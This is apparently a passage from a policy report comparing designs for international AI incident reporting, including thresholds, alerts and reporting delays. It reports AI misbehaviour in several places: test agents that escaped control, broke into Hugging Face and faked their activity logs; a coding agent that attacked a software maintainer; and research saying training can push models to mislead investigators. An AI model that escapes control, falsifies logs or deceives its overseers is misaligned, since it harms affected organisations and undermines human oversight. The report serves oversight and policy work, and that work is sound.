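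Most of them favoured common international rules, partly because companies can otherwise exploit differences between countries. Others doubted that countries with different risk tolerances, capacities and geopolitical interests would agree on any. China's existing rules give some support to the doubters. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI there have had to report "illegal content" to the government, as Wei and Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU asks for reports of serious incidents, so regulators in Beijing and Brussels could both enforce their rules strictly and still receive few reports of the same events.

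People who favour binding duties trust regulators that have legal powers and investigators who do not work for the company. But The Future Society points out that much of the technical expertise sits in national AI safety institutes, which cannot compel companies to act, while the regulators with that power often lack the expertise to interpret a report. It recommends formal links between the two. It also warns that, without enforcement, reporting rules may only lead to incidents being documented faster, without preventing any.

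Safety Gate is the older network closest to GovAI's proposals, because it has a legal duty to notify and requires other countries to follow up. But its duty to alert other countries falls on governments, while GovAI's proposals would mainly bind companies. An AI network on this model would need duties on both. The independent investigator has no real counterpart in any of the three networks and resembles the boards that investigate air and rail accidents.

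Britain's proposed Manchester Compact comes closest to this view. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would seek the agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. GovAI also wants disclosure combined with independent checks. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so the compact may begin as a political promise with no penalty for breaking it.

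### Voluntary exchange that starts small

Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most developed proposal for a voluntary exchange at an online leaders' meeting on 28 October 2026. Finland and Norway hosted it, and it involved 22 countries and the European Commission. Wong argued that what the world knows about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments, businesses and other organisations use the models every day. "As users, we ourselves encounter serious failures or near misses", he said, as quoted in AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

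Many of these cases fall outside existing reporting rules. For example, an AI agent that prepares prescriptions at a hospital in Singapore might confuse two medicines with similar names, and a pharmacist might catch the error before anyone takes the wrong drug. The hospital would probably have no duty to report this to anyone abroad, and the developer might never hear of it, even though a hospital in Kenya that uses the same model for the same task would want to know.

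Wong suggested that interested countries start with a pilot. They would first agree on a set of incident categories and what to record about each incident, then explore secure ways to collect and exchange that information. They could then see what worked and what was difficult in practice, and consider whether to build something wider. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), which draws on remarks published by Wong's office, adds that participation would be voluntary and that the exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. Small groups of countries from different regions would develop the practical tools, building on existing work where they could.

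Starting small would let the participants begin without the United States. American companies built the models behind that summer's incidents, but users in other countries would supply the reports. The participants also would not have to agree first on what the law should require. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, had made a similar point in September when he named incident reporting as common ground for countries that regulate AI differently, according to Lee's *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026).

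The main weakness is that users see what a model did but usually not why. The hospital in the example could describe the confused prescription, but only the developer could examine the model to see whether the same fault affects other drug names. Unless developers take part, the pilot's participants would probably be better at noticing problems than at explaining them.

Wong's model for this is aviation, where investigators study incidents and near misses to improve safety for everyone. His digital minister, Josephine Teo, had already suggested that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, as Lee reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026). Wei and Heim found that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for aviation workers, including separate ones for pilots, flight attendants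 and technicians.

Aviation's safety system is only partly voluntary, and people with different plans for AI cite it. Some see it as a model of blame-free reporting, while CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses the investigative boards that look for the root causes of transport accidents. A country that copied only the voluntary programmes might find that they worked less well without the investigators.

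Of the older networks, the WHO drug programme is most like Wong's pilot. It also began with a few countries and accepts reports before anyone has proved a cause. GlobalRecalls is also voluntary, but it collects decisions that authorities have already made.

Wong does not see voluntary exchange as the final arrangement. Two weeks before the meeting, he called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten requirements, according to Zaidi's *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (2026). The pilot could therefore be a first step towards something closer to binding duties.

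The pilot is only a proposal for now. Finland and Norway said after the meeting that experts from interested countries would continue to discuss how to make AI safer and more secure. They gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot, EconoTimes reported.

### Open monitoring by users, researchers and the press

Companies and governments both have reasons to keep incidents quiet, so some people would rather not depend on either. Sean McGregor began the work that became the AI Incident Database in late 2018, because companies were repeating each other's mistakes and no one kept a shared record of them. Anyone can read such a database, including officials in countries that no company would think to notify. McGregor writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the database also helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common framework for reporting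 incidents.

The events of 2026 support this view. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems episode, but independent researchers described it, so the work of outsiders was still needed despite legal duties.

J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang add that a network built around the largest developers would miss many incidents. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models, which it defines by the money and computing power used to train them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a summary of their memo on the law, argues that training resources are a poor guide to the risk from AI agents. Matias and Zhang would instead assess risk by how independently an agent works, where people use it and which tools it can operate. For example, a modest model with access to a company's bank account may be more dangerous than a powerful one that can only answer questions.

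Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If a criminal runs one on a private computer, its developer can't see the misuse and has nothing to report. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices. Victims of such a worm, or the companies that maintain their networks, would probably notice it first. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer to the organisation that uses the system.

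Matias and Zhang also doubt that investigators can take a model's behaviour at face value. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results, can give the model an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They say scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. If they are right, even an investigator with full legal access to a company could reach the wrong conclusion.

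Matias and Zhang wrote their memo to help New York State improve official reporting, so they are not against it. They recommend common standards, cheaper ways to report and strict rules on conflicts of interest. The OECD monitor also fits only partly into this group, because an organisation of governments runs it. The OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, has called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical safety infrastructure to develop now for frontier AI, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. His examples included a code of conduct for AI developers, so he meant more than news monitoring.

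McGregor, the founder of open monitoring, is disappointed with part of its record. He had hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own databases, but after eight years this has not happened in the way he wanted, and he describes the effort as probably "at an impasse". He blames companies' fear of lawsuits and the political difficulty of collecting data that could increase their liability.

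Wei and Heim are also sceptical about relying on independent databases alone. They reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including nuclear power, rail, pesticides and dams, and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases. Existing AI databases often lack the information engineers would need to learn from a failure. With wider support, the dam industry has built a directory that combines material from several federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections.

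The WHO also monitors open sources for outbreaks, but it can then require the government concerned to reply. If the editors of an AI incident database send a question to OpenAI or the US government, neither has to answer.

### Confidential channels between a few governments

A government may know things about an AI incident that it would never publish or share with 20 other countries. An intelligence service may have discovered them, or the details may show others how to repeat an attack. Some governments are therefore building private channels with one or two other governments.

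The United States and China did not sign the September call. After a summit in September 2026, however, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 had already supported global threat information sharing and emergency response mechanisms, although Wei and Heim were unsure how China would put this into practice.

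The best argument for such a channel is that it could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. Suppose an agent under test at a US company escapes and breaks into a Chinese power utility, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials would see an intrusion coming from the United States and might reasonably suspect the US government. If an American official could tell them within hours that a company's test had gone wrong, and how to shut the agent out, the Chinese officials would have less reason to retaliate. But the American official would first have to know that the test had gone wrong, and in July 2026 even OpenAI did not know this at first.

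Exchange among national AI institutes connects technical staff rather than diplomats. Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models, and many of these belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The governments and companies that signed the Paris call said the network could help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to other countries. A test in one country may reveal the fault that causes an incident in another, although test results are not incident reports.

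Developers voluntarily give some of these institutes access to models before release. The Future Society thinks enforcement powers would damage this relationship, which is a strong reason to keep the institutes separate from regulators. The institutes may hear about a problem earlier than any regulator because they cannot fine anyone for it.

Governments are also making agreements in pairs. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway promised in November 2026 to cooperate more closely on AI security, defence, computing power and international governance. Norway also co-hosted the meeting where Wong proposed his pilot, and it signed the Paris call, so it is pursuing several approaches at once.

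People who prefer private channels trust a few officials to judge what others need to know. The closest older parallel is the confidential side of the International Health Regulations, but under those rules the WHO can warn other countries about a serious risk if a government refuses to cooperate. In a channel between two governments, nobody has that power, and countries outside it may hear nothing. A channel between the United States and China would have done little to help Australia after the Medicare breach.

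### Where the views part, and how they might combine

Wei and Heim identify seven choices that any designer of an incident reporting system has to make. They developed the list mainly with the United States in mind, but it is also useful for comparing international proposals. The table applies it to the four views. Some entries are inferences, because few of the proposals cover all seven choices.

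| Design choice | Binding duties | Voluntary exchange | Open monitoring | Confidential channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning and holding companies to account | Learning | Learning and public awareness | Avoiding crises |
| Who reports to whom | Developers to regulators | Users to participating governments, which exchange the reports | Anyone to a public database | One government or institute to another |
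| Type of incident | Mainly safety | Serious failures of any type | Safety, rights and security | Mainly security |
| How far the risk has gone | Harm; GovAI adds near misses | Harm and near misses | Mostly what reaches the press | Probably only grave events and serious weaknesses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary | By agreement between governments |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | The regulator | Undecided | Often the public | The governments involved |
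| What happens next | Investigation, repairs and shared lessons | Exchange among participants | Publication | Private discussion |

The choice of policy goal affects most of the other choices. A reporting system can be designed to learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them, and Wei and Heim found that few systems manage to do both. The goals conflict because accountability requires the power to punish, while learning requires people to feel safe reporting. Many engineers will stop reporting voluntarily to an agency that can fine their employer. GovAI wants both, and its safe harbour pilots are meant to ease the conflict. Wei and Heim instead suggest running separate systems for the two purposes.

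The question of who should report is perhaps easier to resolve, because the developer has a model's technical records while the deployer sees what happened in practice. The Future Society notes that contracts often prevent them from seeing each other's data. Research on collisions between aircraft and wildlife found that air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7 per cent that had also come from other sources. An AI network that took reports only from developers would miss what other reporters can add.

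McGregor advises governments to start by collecting reports of AI security incidents, because they have decades of experience coordinating information on software vulnerabilities and companies are used to it. Governments could add other kinds of harm later. This narrower approach would probably be quicker to set up, but it would leave out the hospital's confused prescription and, at least at first, most of the harms that ordinary users notice.

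*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (CSET, 2024) proposed combining three kinds of reporting in the United States. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could report whatever they noticed. Each report would include a standard set of information, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents.

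CSET based this view on the experience of other industries. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare, and it expected any single type of reporting to have similar limits in AI. At the time, it found only two organisations actively collecting AI incident reports from the public, and no significant US bill to create a reporting system. State laws have since made some reporting mandatory, but the United States still has no independent investigator for AI incidents.

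The proposal combines much of what supporters of binding duties, voluntary exchange and open monitoring want, but only within one country. It has no equivalent of the private channels between governments, and it does not explain how a report filed in Washington would reach Nairobi. Combining approaches also doesn't remove the conflict between learning from incidents and punishing them, so the separate channels that Wei and Heim recommend may be necessary. The WHO drug programme gives some reason to think that mandatory and voluntary reporting can be combined, because its database holds both reports that companies had to file and reports that doctors and patients chose to send.

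Much of the remaining disagreement is about how people and governments behave in practice. Supporters of the different approaches disagree about what to share, from every near miss to only the gravest events. They also disagree about whether a legal duty to report makes warnings travel faster, or whether companies will still finish their own investigations first. Other disputes are over how to get reports from people who have little to gain by sending them, and whether a government could do anything useful with the reports it receives. Supporters also differ on how much protection to offer those who share, since a promise strong enough to reassure a company may also shield it from the people it has harmed.

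## Which events should trigger an international alert

A reporting threshold is the condition an event must meet before someone has to report it or share it abroad. If governments set it too high, the network will miss early warnings, such as a near miss or a fault that has so far hurt only one or two people. If they set it too low, officials abroad will receive so many alerts that they may overlook an important one.

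Researchers describe these two errors with terms from medical testing. A threshold's sensitivity is the share of important events it catches, and its specificity is the share of unimportant events it leaves out. A rule to share everything would have perfect sensitivity and no specificity. Public health researchers have measured both for the outbreak rules.

### The outbreak questions

Under the International Health Regulations, national officials use a chart in Annex 2 to decide which events to notify to the WHO. The chart starts with four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. A government must notify the WHO of even a single case of these, whatever the circumstances (Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues, 2007, *Global Public Health Security*).

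For other events, officials answer the four questions in the WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*: is the effect on public health serious, is the event unusual or unexpected, is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO. Otherwise, officials reassess the event when they know more.

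An event can qualify under these rules even if its cause is unknown. The fatal pneumonia that appeared in southern China in 2002 would have qualified before anyone identified the SARS virus, because it was both serious and unusual.

The threshold for assessing an event is lower than for notifying it. According to WHO's *IHR Brief 2*, officials must assess any event that may meet even one of the four criteria. They can therefore assess many events at home and report only a few abroad.

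Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested whether officials in different countries would apply the chart in the same way. They sent ten short descriptions of fictional events to 193 National Focal Points, and 142 replied. Seven public health experts judged the same events, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five experts gave it.

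The experts thought that five of the events required notification, and typically 82 per cent of the focal points agreed. They thought that four did not, and only about half of the focal points agreed. The experts were split on the last event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which mainly affects animals. The typical focal point identified four of the five events that required notification but correctly left out only two of the four that did not.

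Officials agreed when common sense was enough to judge an event, and almost all of them considered heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water serious. They disagreed about whether a moderate rise in dengue cases was serious, and whether an infection resistant to every antibiotic was still "unexpected" when resistance was already rising. Half of the answers that divided them most were to the question about international spread.

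Nearly two thirds of the focal points (64 per cent) broke the two-yes rule at least once, which affected 15 per cent of all decisions. Breaking the rule was partly useful, because if they had all followed it strictly, the typical focal point would have left out only one of the four unimportant events, without catching significantly more of the important ones. Officials seem to take the chart seriously in practice. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, about three quarters said they mostly or completely relied on it when deciding whether to notify. But the fictitious events could only test what officials thought they should do, since choosing "notify" in an anonymous survey does not risk a ban on the country's exports.

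*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the questions on 175 past events. One investigator answered them using only the information available at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern.

The experts chose 46 events, and the two-yes rule flagged 44 of them, a sensitivity of 96 per cent. But it would also have flagged 80 of the other 129 events for notification to the WHO, so its specificity was only 38 per cent. About one notification in three would have concerned an event the experts had chosen. The investigator's answers about seriousness matched the experts' later view only half of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the answers about travel and trade restrictions.

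Edelstein and colleagues consider this a good trade-off for outbreaks, because missing an epidemic does far more harm than reading an unnecessary notification. They add that the low specificity would become a problem if countries sent many more notifications. Kohl and colleagues counted 24 American events over four and a half years, which is a manageable number.

AI incidents could be much more common. Suppose that 10,000 events a year are assessed and 100 of them are important. A rule as accurate as the one Edelstein and colleagues tested would catch about 96 of the 100, but it would also trigger alerts for about 6,100 unimportant events. Fewer than two in 100 alerts would concern important events, because those events would make up only 1 per cent of the total rather than 26 per cent.

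The question about international spread would also rule out fewer AI faults than outbreaks. Most outbreaks stay in one country, but a fault in a widely used AI model is usually present in many countries from the start, so the answer would be yes for nearly every such fault. An AI network that copied the two-yes rule would then have to share any of these faults that was also unusual.

### How Safety Gate grades risk

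Under the Safety Gate guidelines, EU product inspectors grade a product's risk as low, medium, high or serious. They work out how the product could injure someone, rate how severe the injury would be, and estimate how likely it is to happen during the product's life. A small chance of death can therefore rank above a large chance of a bruise, and a product can be rated a serious risk before it has hurt anyone.

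An AI network could use the same idea, which would let officials consider what might have happened, but the probability would be hard to estimate. Inspectors can test a toy in a laboratory and look up past accidents with similar toys. In July 2026 nobody had figures on how often a model under test would break into another company's servers, so two careful officials could have graded the same incident very differently.

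### Two AI laws and the Hugging Face breach

The incident definitions in California's and the EU's AI laws mostly depend on harm that has already happened. *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the EU AI Act lists four kinds of harm that make an incident "serious". The table applies both lists to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The last column is an unofficial interpretation of the wording.

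| Law | What must have happened | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, causing death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| SB 53 | A catastrophic risk becomes real: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Far below this level |
| SB 53 | The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no known injury |
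| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | No known case |
| EU AI Act | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Arguable if the agents exposed personal data |
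| EU AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable |

California officials found that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident because most categories on the state's list of reportable incidents require death, injury or enormous damage. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody was physically hurt. A spokesperson for the state's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every cyber incident.

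The best argument for a duty to report in California is based on deception, which the law can cover even when no one is injured. The research group METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. However, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED took this to exclude OpenAI's test. That reading is questionable because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive their developer. Even if the exclusion did not apply, a regulator would have had to show that the deception indicated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

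California's lawmakers chose this narrow definition, while New York's bill at that stage also covered hacks that had the potential for serious harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

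In the EU, lawyers disagree partly about the Act's exemption for models not yet on the market. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) cites three of the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research or development before release, a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means first making it available in the EU. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report for its unreleased prototype, though the other model involved was already on sale.

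They also disagree about the harm. Fischer and Presta write that the breach arguably caused none of the four harms in the Act. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. A lawyer who follows the guidelines will probably find a duty to report, but one who relies on the text of the Act may not.

Companies may often be unsure whether to report an incident, because the law is not entirely clear about how serious it has to be, as Euractiv noted. They can still file a report, and the Commission has made clear that this is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

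Governments may need years to agree on a clearer definition. In 2022, the United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, but four years later it still has no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

### Testing a threshold on ten AI incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a threshold for international use and tested it on ten real incidents. An assessor applies the threshold's eight criteria in order, first checking whether AI helped cause the event and whether the event belongs to an excluded field, such as military use.

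Three kinds of event go straight to the highest level, even if nobody has confirmed any harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a developer's loss of control over a model. For other events, the assessor checks for earlier incidents with the same root cause, identifies the type of harm and rates its severity from 1 to 5. The assessor also considers whether the problem is spreading across borders, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that also exists elsewhere.

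There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
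| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded campaigns of AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A network linked to Russian military intelligence planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
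| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The framework discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. It discarded the targeting case because existing rules exclude military uses, and the shooting because AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. Discarding the ricin plot is worrying for an early warning system, since investigators often establish the role of AI late. The outbreak rules avoid this problem by letting officials report an event before they know its cause.

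Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause existing laws to miss incidents. Some laws require confirmed harm even when the danger calls for earlier action. Some assess each incident alone, so they miss many small harms that add up to a large one. Some use legal definitions that developers cannot easily check against their own data. And some treat every harm as a single event, although some harms continue for years.

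The EU's category of "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" is hard to check. A developer would have to list every such obligation, decide what would infringe it and work out how an infringement would show up in its data. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are easy to check but very high. A data breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 people would fall well below them.

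Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers technology failures at financial firms, the criteria for a serious incident include whether it affects more than 100,000 clients or 10 per cent of users, lasts more than 24 hours, affects two or more EU countries, or costs more than €100,000. A bank's staff could check most of these within a day or two. An AI network could use similar figures for service failures and data breaches, but they would not help with a stolen model that nobody has misused yet.

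The test is better evidence of gaps in existing laws than of how well the new framework works. Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to incidents they had selected, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of those incidents differently. Unlike Haustein's and Edelstein's teams, they had no outside experts to say which outcomes were correct. All ten incidents were prominent, so the test cannot show how many trivial events would meet the framework's criteria.

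Two of the escalations also depended heavily on judgement. The Grok images and the chatbot users' mental health problems each reached level 3 in several categories of harm, but neither reached level 4, the minimum for escalating based on severity. Gomez and colleagues escalated both after considering the cumulative harm, but their framework has no rule for adding up harm across categories, so a stricter assessor might have chosen "alert" instead.

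The framework covers the law only up to April 2026, so the test was too early to include the Hugging Face breach. That breach would probably have gone straight to "escalate", because OpenAI had lost control of its models.

### Alerts before anyone is hurt

The main argument for alerts without confirmed harm is that whoever detects the danger often can't observe the harm. A developer may notice that its model has given someone useful advice on making a weapon, or that a thief has copied the model's weights. Any harm will happen later and somewhere else, and the police who find a victim may not know that a model was involved. If the law requires a report only after harm is confirmed, the developer may never learn that it had something to report.

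Gomez and colleagues would require an alert before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. The list of diseases that governments must always report works similarly. One case of smallpox may harm only one person, but waiting for more cases would use up the time doctors have to contain it.

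GovAI goes further by asking for mandatory reports of near misses in general. The objection is that this could produce too many reports, but the number depends a great deal on the definitions. If "loss of control" includes any agent that goes online without permission, OpenAI would have had to send an alert by the end of June, before the attack on Hugging Face began. But every developer whose agents did the same thing briefly and harmlessly would also have had to send one. If it includes only agents that enter another organisation's systems, there would be far fewer alerts, and OpenAI's could not have come before 9 July.

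Governments could reduce the conflict by setting a lower threshold for domestic reports than for international alerts, as the outbreak rules do. Developers would report near misses to their own regulator, which would pass on only those that could cause severe harm and that other countries could act on. A regulator that decided not to share an event might still have to provide information about it. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* notes that an outbreak below the notification threshold may still fall under other reporting requirements.

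This would leave the domestic regulator to do most of the sorting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. A regulator with too few staff could overlook an important near miss just as easily as an overloaded international centre.

### Grouping small incidents

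An incident that is too minor to share on its own may be one of thousands like it. At the peak of the Grok episode, users were producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, but millions together would rate 4 or 5. An assessor who considered each image separately would never send an alert, but one who had to share every image would send about 160,000 alerts a day at the peak rate.

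The EU already requires financial firms to combine related failures that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues adapt this rule to AI with three types of root cause: a technical fault, a capability of the model, and the context in which people use it. Incidents count together if they share a cause and occur within a set period, which varies with the type of cause.

If a pharmacist in Singapore catches an AI agent confusing two medicines with similar names, that alone would not justify an international alert. But if hospitals in five countries catch the same model making the same mistake within a month, their regulators should probably hear about it, even if no patient has taken the wrong drug.

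This works only if someone receives all five reports and the hospitals describe the mistake in comparable terms. When the same problem affects models from different companies, those companies also have to share data. Sometimes even shared data would not be enough. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues doubt that complete data from every AI developer would have revealed the pattern.

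### Harms that continue for years

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of serious mental health problems such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model could undermine people's ability to think or act for themselves. It found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

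A threshold based on single events does not suit harms like these. They affect people in many countries every week, so they always meet the conditions for an international alert. Recipients would soon ignore weekly alerts, but if officials sent none, they would not warn anyone about a problem affecting hundreds of thousands of people.

Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banking. Banks expect some fraud losses every month, so they set a tolerance, the highest level they will accept, and escalate only when losses exceed it. For AI, an unusual change in how common or severe a harm is would trigger the alert.

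Suppose 7 in every 10,000 users of a chatbot normally show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Regulators might set the tolerance at 9 in 10,000 for four weeks in a row. If an update made the chatbot more inclined to agree with users' delusions, and the rate rose to 10 and stayed there for four weeks, the developer would have to alert regulators in every country where people use it. Regulators could also set a separate tolerance for each country, because a fault in one language might barely change the worldwide rate.

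Before a tolerance could trigger alerts, companies would have to agree on what to count. OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories overlap only partly, so nobody can combine or properly compare their figures. Both companies have published occasional studies, but a tolerance needs continuous measurement. Too few AI incidents are on record to establish what is normal, and the companies hold most of the data that could add to that record.

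If regulators set tolerances around current figures, they accept the harm that half a million people may already be experiencing. Even with better data, a rate that stays high but steady would never trigger an alert, so regulators would need to add a fixed ceiling based on how much harm they consider acceptable. They would also have to check whether a sudden rise was real, because a company that improves its detection will find more cases even if its users are no worse off.

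## Whether a legal duty makes warnings travel faster

Once governments agree which events to share, they usually set a deadline for sharing them. Whether the deadline helps depends on where the delay occurs. The discovery delay runs from the event until someone notices it. The notification delay runs from then until an authority or the affected party hears about it, and the publication delay runs from then until the public hears.

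A reporting deadline normally starts when someone discovers an event or decides that it qualifies, so it can't shorten the time it takes to discover the event. Suppose a company takes 60 days to notice an incident involving its model and 10 more to tell the authorities. A law that cuts the 10 days to 3 would move the warning from day 70 to day 63.

Other legal duties can affect how soon a problem is discovered. The International Health Regulations also oblige governments to build and maintain the capacity to detect outbreaks, as Talwar, Katz and colleagues (2024) note in *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*. A government that opens more laboratories to meet this duty may find the next outbreak sooner.

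### Outbreaks before and after the 2007 rules

The most detailed measurements of these delays are in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, by Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016). They started with the outbreaks that the WHO had published in its Disease Outbreak News over those 19 years. They left out seasonal diseases, single cases, foodborne outbreaks and a few other categories, then searched the web and three services that collect outbreak news for the key dates. They found start dates for 347 outbreaks, of which more than a quarter were cholera and 54 per cent were in Africa.

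They counted every delay from the start of the outbreak, meaning the earliest known symptoms or medical visit. The median was 20 days to discovery, 32 to the first public communication, 36 to laboratory confirmation and 49 to appearance in Disease Outbreak News, which they used as a stand-in for WHO verification. Discovery took longer than any later step, and the public often heard of an outbreak well before the WHO published anything about it.

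| WHO region | Median days to discovery | Median days to public communication |
|---|---|---|
| Western Pacific | 5 | 19 |
| South-East Asia | 13 | 15 |
| Americas | 18 | 23 |
| Europe | 20 | 31 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 26 | 39 |
| Africa | 27 | 43 |

Outside Africa, each region had fewer than 50 outbreaks, so some of these figures are very uncertain. Europe's median time to public communication could plausibly be from 18 to 77 days. But the difference in discovery times between Africa and the Western Pacific is too large to be due to chance. The law is unlikely to explain it, because governments in both regions had the same duties.

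Development may explain part of it. Kluberg and colleagues grouped countries by how much their rank had changed since 1990 in the UN's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The median outbreak took 5 days to discover in the countries that had risen most and 26 days in those that had fallen furthest.

The Western Pacific is unusual because most of its delay came after discovery. The gap between the two medians is about two weeks both there and in Africa, but that is roughly three quarters of the total delay in the Western Pacific and little more than a third in Africa. A deadline for telling others could therefore save a similar number of days in both regions, but the median African outbreak would still go unnoticed for almost four weeks.

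The researchers compared outbreaks before and after 15 June 2007, when the revised International Health Regulations took effect. Discovery was faster afterwards (hazard ratio 1.84, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 2.35), but public communication was not significantly faster (hazard ratio 1.18, 0.93 to 1.49).

The paper wrongly describes the hazard ratio of 1.84 as an "84% reduction in discovery delay". A hazard ratio compares rates, not numbers of days. This one means that on any given day, someone was about 84 per cent more likely to discover an outbreak that was still unnoticed.

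Suppose the chance of discovery was 5 per cent each day before the new rules. The average wait would be 1 divided by 0.05, or 20 days. If the chance rose by 84 per cent to 9.2 per cent, the average wait would fall to about 11 days, a cut of 46 per cent. An 84 per cent cut in the wait would have left about 3 days. The daily chance of discovering a real outbreak isn't constant, so 46 per cent is a rough estimate of the cut.

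It is also doubtful that the law caused the improvement. Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison using 15 June of other years as the dividing line. The ratio was highest for 2005, at 2.01, two years before the rules took effect. If the rules had caused a sudden improvement when they came into force, the ratio should have peaked close to 2007.

Other things were changing at the same time. SARS had alarmed governments in 2003, and internet use was growing quickly. Kluberg and colleagues cite earlier research that linked greater internet use and a freer press to shorter reporting delays.

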